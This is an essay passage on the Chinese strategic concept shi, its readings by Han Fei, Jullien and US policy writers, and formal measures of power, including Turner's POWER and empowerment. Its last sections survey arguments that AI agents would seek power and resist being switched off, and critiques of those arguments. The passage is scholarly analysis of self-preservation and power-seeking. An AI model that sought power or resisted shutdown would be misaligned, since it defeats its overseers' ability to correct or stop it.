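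Han Fei does not allow anyone else to stop a tyrant either. Kings Tang and Wu were traditionally praised for overthrowing Jie and the last Shang king. Zhan Kang (詹康, 2011) notes that Han Fei condemns both for violating a minister's duty to his ruler, and that he gives subjects no right to disobey even a ruler without a legitimate claim. Shen Dao did at least say that the Son of Heaven holds his place for the sake of the world, and that the world does not exist for his. But he also thought a bad law better than none, and the surviving fragments contain no procedure for removing a ruler who does not rule for the world's sake.

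The average ruler also has a harder job than Han Fei suggests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he has to be clever enough to supervise scheming ministers, yet he must not trust his own judgement or interfere in daily business. Han Fei tries to make this attractive by promising that the king will get the credit for successes and his ministers the blame for failures. The same article quotes A. C. Graham's remark that an elementary computer could do everything this ruler does, and that the ministers may be the real rulers. If they are, the critic's question about worth applies to them.

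The critic's point also shows how a ruler's shi differs from that of a boulder above a valley. The boulder can roll only one way, but a throne was as useful to Jie as to Yao. The *Guanzi*, another collection on government, lists six levers that a ruler must keep: to give life and to kill, to enrich and to impoverish, to promote and to demote. A ruler who holds these levers can use them for almost any purpose. Han Fei still advises him to use them only as the law directs, because a king who rewards whomever he likes invites flattery and shows his ministers how to manage him.

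### An office and a battle

A general's shi may last an hour, whereas a king hopes to keep his for life and leave it to his son. The boat and the boulder differ in a similar way, since a well-built boat rises again after a small push down, while a boulder pushed off its ledge does not return. A good office also recovers from small disturbances, and using it can make it stronger, because every order that people obey leads them to expect obedience next time. By contrast, a general who repeats a successful ambush teaches the enemy to look for it.

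Zhou contrasts Sunzi's use of variation, surprise and deception with Shen Dao's reliance on fixed, public procedures. Liao Yuzheng (2025) similarly describes Han Fei as trying to hold a changing shi in place to secure the king's position. Liao doesn't think the faults in Han Fei's theory prove that his programme must fail in practice, because ambitious rulers can keep repairing it.

The contrast is less sharp for Han Fei than for Shen Dao. Han Fei wants the laws to be clear to everyone, but he tells the ruler to keep his techniques for controlling ministers "hidden in the breast". He quotes a saying that superiors and inferiors fight a hundred battles a day. A king who shows no preferences that ministers could exploit resembles Master Sun's formless army. The word was not always tied to permanence in politics, either. Mencius quotes a proverb from Qi that wisdom is not as good as riding on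 shi, and a hoe not as good as waiting for the season. He uses it to urge a ruler to act at once, because people under harsh governments would welcome a kind one, and half the usual effort would achieve twice as much.

An office can also lose its shi while its holder keeps the title. In chapter 7, Han Fei tells how Tian Chang, a minister of Qi, obtained ranks and salaries from his lord and handed them out to other officials, and lent grain to the people in generous measures. The duke had given up control of rewards, and Tian Chang killed him. In Song, the minister Zihan offered to take over punishments, since the people hated them, and leave rewards to his ruler. The ruler agreed and soon lost control of the state. Tian Chang's descendants later took the throne of Qi and, as kings, supported Shen Dao's academy.

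## Planned force or cultivated tendency: Jullien's reading and its critics

François Jullien, a French philosopher and sinologist, holds that European thinkers have mostly understood success as the result of carrying out a plan, while Chinese thinkers have mostly understood it as the result of helping along a change already under way. He treats shi as the key to the Chinese view. Tian Chang's rise to power in Qi can be read either way. He may have planned to seize power and done so step by step, or he may have seen that people were already turning away from the duke and encouraged this until only a small push was needed.

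### The model and the slope

Jullien trained in Greek philosophy before he took up Chinese. His book on shi came out in French in 1992 and in English, as *The Propensity of Things*, in 1995. According to Zone Books' page for the translation, he follows the word from strategy and politics into calligraphy, painting, literary theory and reflection on history.

Jullien's *The Propensity of Things* begins with the puzzle that shi can mean either the way things stand, which is static, or the power they have, which is dynamic. A review with the same title quotes him asking how anyone can think about movement in terms of arrangement. He answers that an arrangement already tends in some direction. A round stone on a slope may be at rest, but anyone can see which way it will roll. He writes that this kind of potential originates "not in human initiative" but in "the very disposition of things". He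 calls this tendency a "propensity", a word he took from Leibniz, as Zhao points out in *Contesting Confucius*. Leibniz is an odd source for an idea that Jullien wants to set against European thought.

Jullien applied the idea to war and diplomacy in *A Treatise on Efficacy* (1997, English 2004). Henkel's review, also titled *A Treatise on Efficacy*, summarizes his argument that Europeans, believing somebody had created the world, looked for an intention behind it and a standard that things in it ought to meet. They thought about human action in the same way, first forming a model and then trying to make the world match it. Aristotle's person of practical wisdom chooses an end and reasons back from it to a step he can take now. More than two thousand years later, the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz still thought of strategy as a plan, although he saw that enemies are unpredictable and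 events keep spoiling plans. On this view, the passage of time worked against the general, and opportunities were a matter of luck.

Jullien's Chinese strategist, who has no model to defend, looks for whatever in the situation already favours him, helps it develop, and avoids battle until the result is nearly settled. His main skill is noticing ji 幾, the first faint beginning of a change. The character is ji 機 (trigger) without the sign for wood. The blog post *Potential of Situation (vs Initiative of the Subject)*, from The Way of Emptiness, quotes a later book in which Jullien compares strategy to gradually bending a situation like a slope so that the effects rush down by themselves.

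Before Jullien's advice can help a strategist decide when to act, he has to know whether an advantage will grow or shrink without further help. Suppose it grows by 20 per cent a month. One unit of effort at the start then grows to about 8.9 units after a year (1.2 to the twelfth power), and a general who waited until then would need nearly nine times the effort to get the same result. But if the advantage shrinks by 20 per cent a month, only 0.07 of the early unit remains after a year, and he should wait until just before the battle.

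### The farmer who pulled his shoots

A story from Mencius illustrates helping a tendency without forcing it. A farmer in the state of Song worried that his shoots were not growing, so he pulled each one up a little. He came home exhausted and told his family that he had helped the grain to grow. His son ran to the field and found the shoots withered. Mencius criticises people who pull, but also those who never weed because they think effort is useless.

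A former US Marine officer who now studies Chinese philosophy and foreign policy uses this story to explain shi in an article for The Conversation. The farmer can improve the soil, remove weeds and bring water, but he cannot make the plants grow. The article connects this with wuwei 無為, literally "non-action", which in Daoist thought means disturbing things as little as possible and doing only what is necessary for a situation to fulfil its potential. Jullien makes the same connection and cites the Daoist saying about doing nothing and leaving nothing undone.

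The word wuwei does not occur in the *Art of War*. The article replies that readers of the time would have known how nurturing shi was related to wuwei. But they would also have known other ideas, including the Mohists' engineering and Xunzi's insistence on good government, and shared background alone would let an interpreter read any of these into the book. A better argument is that some of the book's advice is similar in substance to wuwei. Master Sun admires the general who wins where winning is easy, and thinks it best to subdue an enemy without fighting.

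Growing grain is also an imperfect model for commanding an army, because a farmer has no enemy working against him. Mencius told the story to illustrate the cultivation of one's own qi 氣, which is also the word for soldiers' morale, and it suits that ingredient of shi well. Wang Jian fed and rested his men behind their walls until they were eager to fight, much as a good farmer tends his crop and lets it grow. A general who burns his boats to make frightened men brave is closer to the farmer in the story, who pulled on his sprouts to make them grow faster.

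Jullien does not present non-forcing action as necessarily gentle. The University of Hawai'i Press summary of *A Treatise on Efficacy* describes his strategist as someone who manipulates his own troops as well as the enemy. His main political example is the kind of state that Han Fei recommended. The ruler does very little himself because he has fixed rewards and punishments so that people do what he wants out of fear and self-interest, and they denounce one another without his having to watch them. "Once set in motion, the wheels turn automatically," Jullien writes, in a passage quoted by the cultural theorist Joyce Liu in *Re-Reading Zhang Taiyan against François Julien* (2023).

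### Finding shi and making it

Chapter 1 of the *Art of War* poses some difficulty for Jullien's reading, because the general there makes shi, and does so after a careful calculation. Jullien can fairly answer that counting the strengths of the two sides is a way of examining the situation without picturing how the battle should go. The verb "makes" is harder to explain if the potential does not come from human initiative.

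Sun Bin's ambush at Maling looks very much like the kind of plan Aristotle recommends, in which the planner chooses an end and works back to the present. Jullien could reply that Pang Juan already despised the soldiers of Qi, and that Sun Bin only went along with his contempt. That is true, but it leaves a much smaller contrast, between plans that use existing tendencies and plans that ignore them, and European generals have made plenty of the first kind. Helmuth von Moltke, who led the Prussian general staff in the wars of 1866 and 1870, warned that no plan of operations reaches with certainty beyond the first meeting with the enemy's main force. Jullien might answer that Moltke still began with a plan and regarded change as a threat to it, but Sun Bin's plan could also have failed if Pang Juan had sent scouts ahead.

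Anyone who cultivates a favourable tendency must have an end in view, because a tendency is favourable only to someone who wants something. At Maling, the Wei army's growing overconfidence helped Qi at Wei's expense. Jullien's strategist must therefore want to win, even if he leaves open where and how he will do it.

The early history of the word fits both readings. The same character was used for planting a tree, which relies on growth the planter can't produce himself, and for setting a net, which is a device built for a purpose. The planter and the trapper both choose a place, do some work and wait, which also reasonably describes what Master Sun's general does.

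Jullien sometimes makes a more modest claim that avoids these objections. Henkel quotes him as denying that he wants to invent a separate Chinese mentality, and as saying that one tradition has developed what the other has left undeveloped. Moltke and Sun Bin do not contradict a claim about emphasis. But showing a difference of emphasis requires a broad comparison, and the *Treatise* mainly compares two Chinese sources, Sunzi and the *Guiguzi* (a text on persuasion and diplomacy), with two European ones, Clausewitz and Machiavelli.

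### One Chinese thought or many

The Swiss sinologist Jean François Billeter attacked Jullien's whole approach in a short 2006 book, *Contre François Jullien*. According to Zhao, Billeter traces Jullien's China back to the Jesuit missionaries, who praised the empire's institutions because they hoped to convert it through the emperor. Voltaire and his allies then used this flattering picture against their own government. Billeter also complains that Jullien picks single notions from many texts and seldom quotes any at length. He argues that this makes Chinese thinkers appear "as if they had always agreed as a group", in a passage translated in ICDS's *How Should We Understand China?* (2020).

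Classical Chinese thinkers disagreed about shi. Xunzi rejected the Lord of Linwu's reliance on advantage and deception, Wu Qi told his ruler that virtue protected a state better than mountains, and the critic in chapter 40 of the *Han Feizi* compared a bad man who had shi to a tiger with wings. Anyone proposing a theory of what "the Chinese" thought about shi has to choose between these views or explain why the disagreement doesn't matter.

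Billeter has a political explanation for the outlook Jullien describes. He argues that from the Han dynasty on, emperors and their advisers rebuilt Chinese culture to make imperial rule seem part of the natural order. People who grew up in that culture became clever at choosing means and adapting to circumstances, but did not ask what the whole arrangement was for. This may explain why later readers valued adaptation so highly, but not why Master Sun wrote about shi, because most of the *Art of War* is older than the empire. Zhao, who accepts much of the criticism of Jullien, adds that Billeter judges Chinese philosophy by modern liberalism, itself a recent European product.

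Jullien replied in 2007. Carpanini (2016), in *On Jullien's Reply to Billeter's Critique*, concentrates on Jullien's objection that scholars treat European philosophy as the work of people thinking but Chinese philosophy as an effect of political power. Jullien also questions the "I" in Descartes's "I think", because every thinker uses a shared language and shared categories. He wants scholars to study how each tradition used the resources of its language. His demand for equal treatment is reasonable, but it answers the charge about politics better than the charge about unity, since Xunzi and the Lord of Linwu shared a language and still disagreed about how to win a war.

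Jullien's defenders describe his method in ways that are hard to reconcile. Pieret (2011), in *Efficacité et efficience selon François Jullien*, writes that Jullien starts from an "elsewhere" and not from an "other". But Vėželis (2026), in *China as the Absolute Other and Mirror of the West*, a sympathetic account, reports Jullien's working hypothesis that the Chinese language is the absolute other of Greek. Vėželis lists Billeter among the notable critics without answering him, and presents China as a way for Europeans to notice their own unexamined assumptions. A picture of China can serve that purpose even if it is inaccurate, but someone who wants to know what Master Sun meant by shi needs a more accurate one.

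Liu accepts Jullien's analysis of how rulers used shi to control people, but objects to his conclusion that the people therefore never resisted. Citing the historian Jian Bozan, she writes that each dynasty saw 300 to 400 insurrections. That figure can hardly be right for every dynasty, since the Qin lasted fifteen years and the Han about four centuries, but even a small fraction of that number would be enough to support her objection. Jullien could reply that he is describing what philosophers taught, not what peasants did, so she also names critical thinkers. Some, such as Shang Yang and Li Si, are strange choices, because they changed the law to make the ruler of Qin stronger.

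Liu's main example is Zhang Taiyan (1869–1936), a scholar and revolutionary imprisoned twice for his political writing. Zhang used Buddhist texts to reread the *Zhuangzi*, a Daoist classic, and concluded that everything is a seed of what other things may become. Liu takes this to mean that shi has many sources and that a chance meeting can change its course. Jullien also allows some openness, but thinks an unavoidable process of regulation is at work in the long run. The story of Hua Yuan's charioteer supports Zhang's view over Jullien's, because one man who had missed a meal changed the course of a battle.

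By Zhang's time, Chinese writers already knew European thought, and Jullien's claims are mostly about the centuries before that. But Zhang's Buddhism raises a wider problem. Jullien chose China because he wanted a culture with no links to Europe, and according to Zhao he ruled out India because Sanskrit is related to Greek. Yet Buddhism came to China from India, and translators spent centuries putting its scriptures into Chinese. Later Chinese philosophy was therefore less isolated than Jullien's method requires, though this does not affect the *Art of War*, which was written before Buddhism reached China.

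Liu also traces Jullien's view of the Chinese as conformist to his stay in China in 1974–75, when the government was campaigning for the Legalists (the school of Han Fei) and against Confucius, and loudspeakers broadcast quotations from Mao. Zhao dates Jullien's time in Shanghai and Beijing to 1975–77, so it is unclear how much of the campaign he saw. In any case, how Jullien formed his view does not show that it is false.

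### Laws, capacities and courage

Jullien contrasts shi with scientific laws as well as with plans. To explain how a stone falls, a physicist states its starting position and deduces its path from laws such as gravitation. Jullien thinks Europeans wanted a theory of war to work like this, with numbers, weapons and supplies as the starting conditions. In "Rethinking shi and laws in a contemporary context" (2015, title translated from Chinese), the philosopher Cheng Kai-yuan finds the contrast illuminating but thinks recent Western philosophy has complicated it.

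Cheng starts with Nancy Cartwright, a philosopher of science who argues that laws are seldom strictly true. A magnetic stone falling through a magnetic field, for example, will not follow the path that gravity alone would give it. Scientists protect the law by adding "other things being equal", but have never settled which other things. Cartwright concludes that things have capacities, and that laws only describe what those capacities do in a sufficiently stable arrangement. She calls such an arrangement a "nomological machine", one that produces lawlike behaviour. John Heil, a metaphysician, similarly regards dispositions as real even when they are never manifested, so salt would be soluble even in a world without water.

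This is close to shi, as Cheng says, but he sees a difference in that Cartwright and Heil place a capacity inside the thing that has it, whereas Chinese speakers talk of "making shi" (zaoshi 造勢). He gives the example of courage, which Western philosophers usually treat as a trait of the person. On the ancient Chinese view, courage also depends on the surroundings, and soldiers posted at the edge of a cliff will all be brave. He suggests a religious reason for the Western view, because God could not fairly judge people whose courage depended on where somebody had put them. That is speculative, though Master Sun's advice not to demand victory of individuals does shift blame away from them.

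Cartwright's machine narrows the difference further, because an engineer can build one. Shi is more like the machine than like any single capacity, since a stone's roundness belongs to the stone but its shi also depends on the slope. An ordinary Western example is a key, which can no longer open a door once somebody has changed the lock, although the key itself is the same. Cheng notes that the philosopher Jennifer McKitrick has defended such external dispositions. Europeans may therefore have the idea of shi even if they lack a convenient word for it.

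A 2026 abstract from Hong Kong, *"Shì" (势) as a sociological concept*, suggests that sociologists need the word in their long argument over whether social conditions (structure) or people's choices (agency) explain what happens. It recommends shi because the concept covers both objective possibilities and strategies for acting on them, and describes a changing situation from the viewpoint of the people in it. This fits the *Art of War* better than a choice between planning and cultivation does, since the general finds the hill but decides when to release the stone. The abstract also proposes that shi can help with questions of "ought" and "is", which seems much less likely. Han Fei's critic was right that a throne gives a good king and a tyrant the same potential, so knowing how much shi a ruler has does not show how he should use it.

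### Shi as an explanation of Chinese policy

Warp, Weft, and Way's *François Jullien and the Hazards of "Chinese" Reality* argues that Jullien cannot deal with present-day politics in the Chinese-speaking world, though he has at least tried. Liu reports that Jullien calls Mao an heir of Sunzi because on the Long March Mao retreated, avoided battle and waited for the situation to improve. Zhao summarises a 2005 newspaper interview in which Jullien attributed Deng Xiaoping's economic success to a Chinese understanding of effectiveness.

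American strategy writers have used shi in a similar way. David Lai's 2004 monograph for the US Army War College recommended the game of Go as a way to learn it. Henry Kissinger's *On China* (2011) brought the term to a much larger readership. The book opens with Mao drawing a lesson for the 1962 war with India from an event about 1,300 years earlier. John Sullivan, a former US Army China specialist, is unimpressed by this in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing The Hundred-Year Marathon*. He says that Americans look to Greece and Rome for military analogies, and that those who talk about Athens and Sparta rarely propose to copy Pericles.

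Michael Pillsbury, a former Pentagon official, makes the most ambitious claim. He argues in *The Hundred-Year Marathon* (2015) that Chinese hardliners are following a secret strategy, drawn from the Warring States period, to replace the United States as the leading power by 2049. Shi is one of the strategy's nine elements. In *A Shaky Case for Chinese Deception*, Mattis (2015) explains Pillsbury's shi as the changing structure of a situation, or events' own momentum. It can turn for or against a state, so leaders must detect the turn early.

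Pillsbury's chief example is China's opening to the United States. In his 2017 testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *American Leadership in the Asia-Pacific, Part 4*, he says that in 1969 Mao correctly judged the shi that was pushing China away from the Soviet Union and towards the West. Mao sped this up by inviting President Nixon to Beijing and by testing two hydrogen bombs near the Soviet border. In October 1970 he sent another signal by having the American journalist Edgar Snow stand beside him at a parade, but Washington missed it.

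Mattis finds earlier signals from the American side. Nixon wrote in 1967 that the United States could not leave China outside the family of nations forever. On 1 February 1969, less than two weeks after taking office, he asked his staff to encourage the idea that his government was exploring better relations, and four days later he ordered a review of China policy. The bomb tests are weak evidence of a message, because China had only one nuclear test site. Mattis thinks the Chinese probably took advantage of American eagerness, but that Mao did not create it.

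The evidence that Mao was thinking about shi is thin. Pillsbury says that several Chinese generals told him the opening to the United States was a striking use of it, but also that China has not released internal documents explaining the decision. This is hard to reconcile with a passage from his book, quoted in The Strategy Bridge's review, which says that other scholars lacked the internal planning documents that show how the Chinese use ancient axioms. Those documents may concern a later period, but then they are not evidence of Mao's thinking about the opening to Nixon.

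The testimony includes a more useful source, the advice of four marshals whom Mao consulted in 1969. One of them recommended the example of Zhuge Liang, who allied with one rival state against another in the third century. Another wanted to study Stalin's 1939 pact with Hitler. They described American policy with a Chinese proverb about sitting on a mountain to watch two tigers fight. The marshals reasoned from historical examples, but one of these was European, and they applied the proverb to Americans who had presumably never heard it. None of them mentions shi in the remarks Pillsbury quotes.

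McKinney (2016), in *Michael Pillsbury's China Nightmare*, argues that the US-China opening needs no special Chinese explanation. China feared a Soviet attack, the United States wanted an honourable way out of Vietnam, and the two joined against a Soviet Union that threatened both. China's ambition is not peculiar either, because states have wanted to be great since ancient Greece. Sullivan makes a similar point about a defector's story of King Goujian of Yue, who endured years of hardship before taking revenge on Wu. The story is about as well known in China as David and Goliath is in the West, but Pillsbury treated it as a clue to a secret Chinese strategy and flew to China to check it.

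### What would count as evidence

Shi can easily become an explanation that fits whatever happens. The article in The Conversation applies it to Taiwan and describes two possibilities. If the trend favours Beijing, because Taiwan is losing diplomatic allies and is drawn to China's economy, a nudge to keep the United States out is enough. If the trend is going the other way, because more people in Taiwan feel Taiwanese, Beijing may need to look strong. An observer who doesn't know how Beijing's leaders judge the trend cannot predict what they will do, but can explain either patience or pressure afterwards.

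The same article attributes the People's Republic's 1971 admission to the United Nations to decades of patient friendship with small states. That friendship may well have won Beijing the votes, but any government short of a majority would have courted small states. The UN's membership more than doubled between 1949 and 1971, largely because colonies became independent.

Such cases are weak evidence that shi guided a decision, as a rough calculation shows. If a government guided by shi had a 90 per cent chance of approaching the United States in 1969, and one that simply feared the Soviet Union had an 80 per cent chance, someone who began by thinking the two explanations equally likely should now give the first a probability of 53 per cent (0.9 divided by 1.7). A record of a meeting in which Mao compared his choices in terms of shi would be much stronger evidence. If a government guided by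 shi had a 30 per cent chance of leaving such a record, and one not guided by it had a 3 per cent chance, the record would raise the same person's estimate from 50 to 91 per cent.

Even then, the word alone would not be enough. Shi has passed into daily life, according to the abstract from Hong Kong, and the modern Chinese words for "situation" (xingshi 形势), "trend" (qushi 趋势) and "advantage" (youshi 优势) all contain it. A Chinese official can hardly write a report on foreign affairs without using the character. The record would have to show that an idea from the military classics changed his decision.

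Attention to trends is not distinctive either. Some German generals before 1914 wanted war soon because they expected Russia to become too strong, a view they could reach without reading Sunzi. Better evidence of influence would be a choice that the concept recommends and ordinary calculation does not, especially a harmful one. For instance, a government might reject a good settlement because it was convinced that it would soon get everything it wanted without further effort. If its internal papers recorded that reason and cited the classics, and if governments without those classics seldom made the same mistake, the case for influence would be fairly good.

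Alastair Iain Johnston, a Harvard political scientist, compared texts with decisions in *Cultural Realism* (1995). Fairbank Center's *Alastair Iain Johnston* lists it alongside "Shaky Foundations" (2019), his article on the ideas behind Donald Trump's China policy, which criticises Pillsbury's book. In *Cultural Realism* he studied the Seven Military Classics, which include the *Art of War*, and the Ming dynasty's policy towards the Mongols. He found that the classics mostly treat force as an effective way to deal with enemies, and that Ming officials tended to prefer it when they thought they were strong enough. This is some evidence that policy matched the classics, but a theory of plain power politics would predict the same policy. His findings give little support to the idea that Chinese strategists habitually wait for a tendency to produce the result they want.

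## Formal measures of power: counting options, averaging over goals, measuring influence

Whether shi is just another name for having many options depends on how we define that. Economists and computer scientists have given exact definitions. One definition counts the options, another averages how well an agent could do across many possible goals, and a third measures how much an agent's actions affect what it later observes.

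### Counting options

Economists who study freedom of choice compare menus, meaning sets of options from which a person may pick one. The simplest measure is the option count, on which a menu of three meals offers more freedom than a menu of two, whatever the meals are. This looks crude, but Pattanaik and Xu (1990) proved that anyone who accepts three plausible axioms has to rank menus in this way. In plain words, the axioms are:

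- All menus with a single option offer equal freedom, because none of them gives a choice.
- A menu of two different options offers more freedom than a menu with only one of them.
- Adding the same new option to two menus does not change which of them offers more freedom.

Suppose a traveller might go by train, blue car or red car. By the first axiom, a menu with only the train offers the same freedom as a menu with only the blue car. If we add the red car to both, the third axiom keeps them equal, so a train and a car offer the same freedom as two cars of different colours. Repeating such steps shows that all menus of the same size offer equal freedom, and the second axiom then ranks larger menus above smaller ones.

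Most people would say that the train and the car offer more freedom than the two cars. The third axiom conflicts with this judgment because it ignores whether a new option resembles one already on the menu. The other standard objection is that the options may be worthless. The first axiom treats a single rotten meal as equal to a single good one, so five rotten meals count as more freedom than four good ones. Pattanaik and Xu call simple counting "naive", and their proof can equally be a reason to reject an axiom. Later economists have tried counting only the options that matter to the person choosing, or measuring how widely the options differ. Both methods need information about preferences or similarity that the menu alone does not contain.

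### Averaging over goals

In computer science, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and writes its formal version as POWER. It uses a standard model from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. The world is always in one of a limited number of states. At each step the agent takes an action, which determines the next state or the odds of each possible next state. A goal gives every state a number, its reward, and the agent collects the reward of whatever state it is in. Later rewards count for less, because each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 that is ten steps away is worth about 0.35 now.

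For a single goal R, the value of a position s is the largest discounted total that an agent starting there can collect. If V(R, s) stands for that value and R(s) for the reward at s itself, the definition is:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over goals R of [V(R, s) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. The fraction in front turns a total into a reward per step. An agent that collects a reward r at every future step has a total of γr/(1 − γ), and multiplying by the fraction gives r again.

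Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck forever in one state gets 1/2 per step on average, so its POWER is 1/2. An agent that can settle in either of two rooms gets the larger of two random numbers, which averages 2/3. With n rooms, its POWER is n/(n + 1). Turner and colleagues also work out an intermediate case, where the agent can stay in one room indefinitely but must leave the other after one step, so it can spend only half its time in the second room even if it prefers it. When γ is 0.9, its POWER in the first room is about 0.59.

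Extra rooms add less and less to POWER. The second adds 0.17, but the tenth adds less than 0.01. A room that has no reward under any goal adds nothing, so POWER also excludes the rotten meals. It avoids counting the second car as an extra option only if every goal gives both cars the same reward. If their rewards are independent random numbers, the second car adds as much as a train would. The result therefore depends on which goals someone chooses to average over.

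### Swapping the rewards

Turner and colleagues also proved that keeping options open is best for most goals. Suppose an agent can turn left and be shut down permanently, or turn right and settle in room A or room B, and that it cares only about its long-run average reward. Any three different rewards, such as 5, 2 and 0, can be assigned to shutdown, room A and room B in six ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of these, so the agent does better by turning right in the other four.

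The general proof relies on swapping rewards between states. If a goal favours being off, exchanging its rewards for "off" and room A produces a goal that favours turning right. Different goals of the first kind always become different goals of the second kind, so the first kind cannot be more numerous. The goals that rate B highest favour turning right both before and after the swap, which makes the second kind more numerous. The same reasoning works whenever the options after one action include a relabelled copy of the options after another. Because the proof works by swapping rewards, "most goals" here refers to the ways of reassigning one goal's rewards among the states. Turner and colleagues show that at least half of these reassignments (leaving ties aside) favour the action with more options.

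In the video game Pac-Man, a player who runs into a ghost reaches a single "game over" state, while one who stays alive can still reach thousands of other lasting situations. Not dying at once is therefore better for most reward functions, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real score.

More POWER is not always better. In one published example, an action that leads to a POWER of 3/4 is best for only a third of random goals, while an action that leads to 2/3 is best for the rest. A row of three rooms with one-way doors gives the same figures. An agent can settle in any of the three if it enters at the first room, but only in the last two if it enters at the second. For two-thirds of goals, though, the best room is the second or third, and entering at the first delays the agent.

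### Measuring influence

In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed "empowerment", a measure that needs no goals. They modelled the world as a communication channel from an agent's actions to its later sensor readings, and defined empowerment as the most information that the agent's next few actions can send through that channel.

Empowerment is measured in bits. An agent that can turn a lamp on or off and see whether it is on has one bit of empowerment. If the switch does the opposite of what the agent intends one time in four, empowerment drops to about 0.19 bits, and if the switch is wrong half the time, it drops to zero. Empowerment is also zero if the switch works perfectly but the agent cannot tell whether the lamp is on.

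When every action has a predictable result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can bring about. On an open floor, an agent that can stand still or step in any of four directions can reach five squares, so its empowerment for one step is 2.3 bits. In a corner it can reach three, so its empowerment is 1.6 bits. When results are predictable, empowerment ranks positions exactly as a count of outcomes does, so the problem with the rotten meals applies to it too.

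The three measures differ more when results are unpredictable. In the table below, an agent chooses a door once and stays permanently in the room behind it. The agent can see which room it is in, and the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1.

| Situation | Option count (doors) | POWER | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One door | 1 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| Two doors to different rooms | 2 | 0.67 | 1 bit |
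| Ten doors to different rooms | 10 | 0.91 | 3.3 bits |
| Ten doors, each to a random room | 10 | 0.50 | 0 bits |

Turner and colleagues object that empowerment depends on an arbitrary choice of how many steps to look ahead. They describe a position whose empowerment keeps changing as that number alternates between odd and even. They also object that empowerment is measured at one moment at a time. Suppose an agent sets a light to red or green tonight and may or may not be able to choose again tomorrow. It can produce four sequences of colours if it gets a second choice, but only two if it doesn't. In both cases it can produce two observations on each night considered separately, so its empowerment is one bit. POWER is higher when the agent can choose twice. Turner and colleagues accept that measuring information about the whole sequence might solve this problem.

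### From the theorems to AI

Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that AI agents with very different goals would want many of the same things, such as survival and resources, because these help with almost any goal. Bostrom called this instrumental convergence, and the swapping proof gave it a mathematical form. If being off is worse for most goals, and designers cannot specify exactly the goal they want, a capable agent may well resist when they try to switch it off. In the doctoral dissertation *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) puts the chance that misaligned AI will wipe out humanity within fifty years at about 70 per cent.

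The theorems support only part of that argument. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents would gather resources at others' expense, and they caution that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI will seek power. The theorems also assume that the agent always finds the best possible plan. Under a measure based on perfect play, every lottery player has the power to win, because some plan would have them pick the winning ticket.

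An example in an appendix to their paper shows how much this assumption matters. Going left leads to two possible endings, both easy to find. Going right leads to three, but two each require one particular action out of an astronomical number. With perfect play and random rewards, POWER is 2/3 on the left and 3/4 on the right. An agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find the two hidden endings, so in practice its POWER is 2/3 on the left and 1/2 on the right. Turner and colleagues therefore define a second version of POWER, which uses the best plan the agent knows.

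Later work relied less on the assumption of perfect play. The dissertation extends the swapping argument to any "retargetable" decision method, meaning one that somebody can redirect to a different outcome by changing its settings. For example, a program that accepts the first good-enough outcome can be retargetable. The dissertation also shows that when more power is at stake, a larger share of settings leads to power-seeking. In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar applied similar reasoning to trained agents. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) cites such work as showing that power-seeking can remain likely without perfect training, though still under simplifying assumptions.

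### Random goals

The assumption of a neutral spread of goals has proved harder to defend. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that an AI's desires are random, but lets the agent care about how an outcome is reached as well as the outcome itself. An agent that wants to calculate the digits of π might not want to interrupt this to conquer anyone. In a single choice between two actions, an agent with random desires is equally likely to prefer either. But Gallow finds a bias towards actions that leave less to chance. In one illustration with three options, the agent picks the most predictable about 38 per cent of the time and the least predictable about 29 per cent.

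Gallow also finds biases towards keeping one's present desires and towards having more choices later. In one game, an agent can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. With ten prizes and random desires, it likes the first one best only one time in ten, so it will usually wait. This agrees with the result about keeping options open, but Gallow denies that it amounts to a bias towards survival. Suppose the agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, after which it faces the same choice again if it survives. Many more plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, so an agent with random desires that picks a whole plan in advance will probably start by playing, at a one-in-six risk of death.

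Having more options can also be a drawback, because the options take time to consider and may make others resentful. Gallow adds that one outcome can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. Someone asked for a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either.

Other philosophers have challenged different steps of the argument. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that a rational agent has to preserve its goals, which casts doubt on one of the biases Gallow identifies. Nathaniel Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that the whole debate needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal.

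In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a limited version of the thesis. Tarsney considers only final outcomes and their probabilities, instead of rewards collected at every step. If one position lets an agent do everything it could do from another, and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the first. If the first position is better in every direction, as it might be with a large enough supply of some all-purpose resource, the agent is practically certain to choose it, and may even accept a loss or run a risk to get there. But these conditions are demanding, since most real choices open some possibilities and close others.

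A choice that leads to more options doesn't necessarily attract more agents. In one of Tarsney's examples, going up gives a 1/2 chance of outcome 1 and a 1/3 chance of outcome 2. Going down offers two gambles. One gives a 1/3 chance of outcome 1 and a 1/2 chance of outcome 2, and the other gives a 1/6 chance of outcome 1 and a 2/3 chance of outcome 2. Every gamble has a 1/6 chance of a third outcome. Agents that prefer outcome 1 to outcome 2 go up and the others go down, so agents with random goals divide evenly, even though going down offers twice as many gambles.

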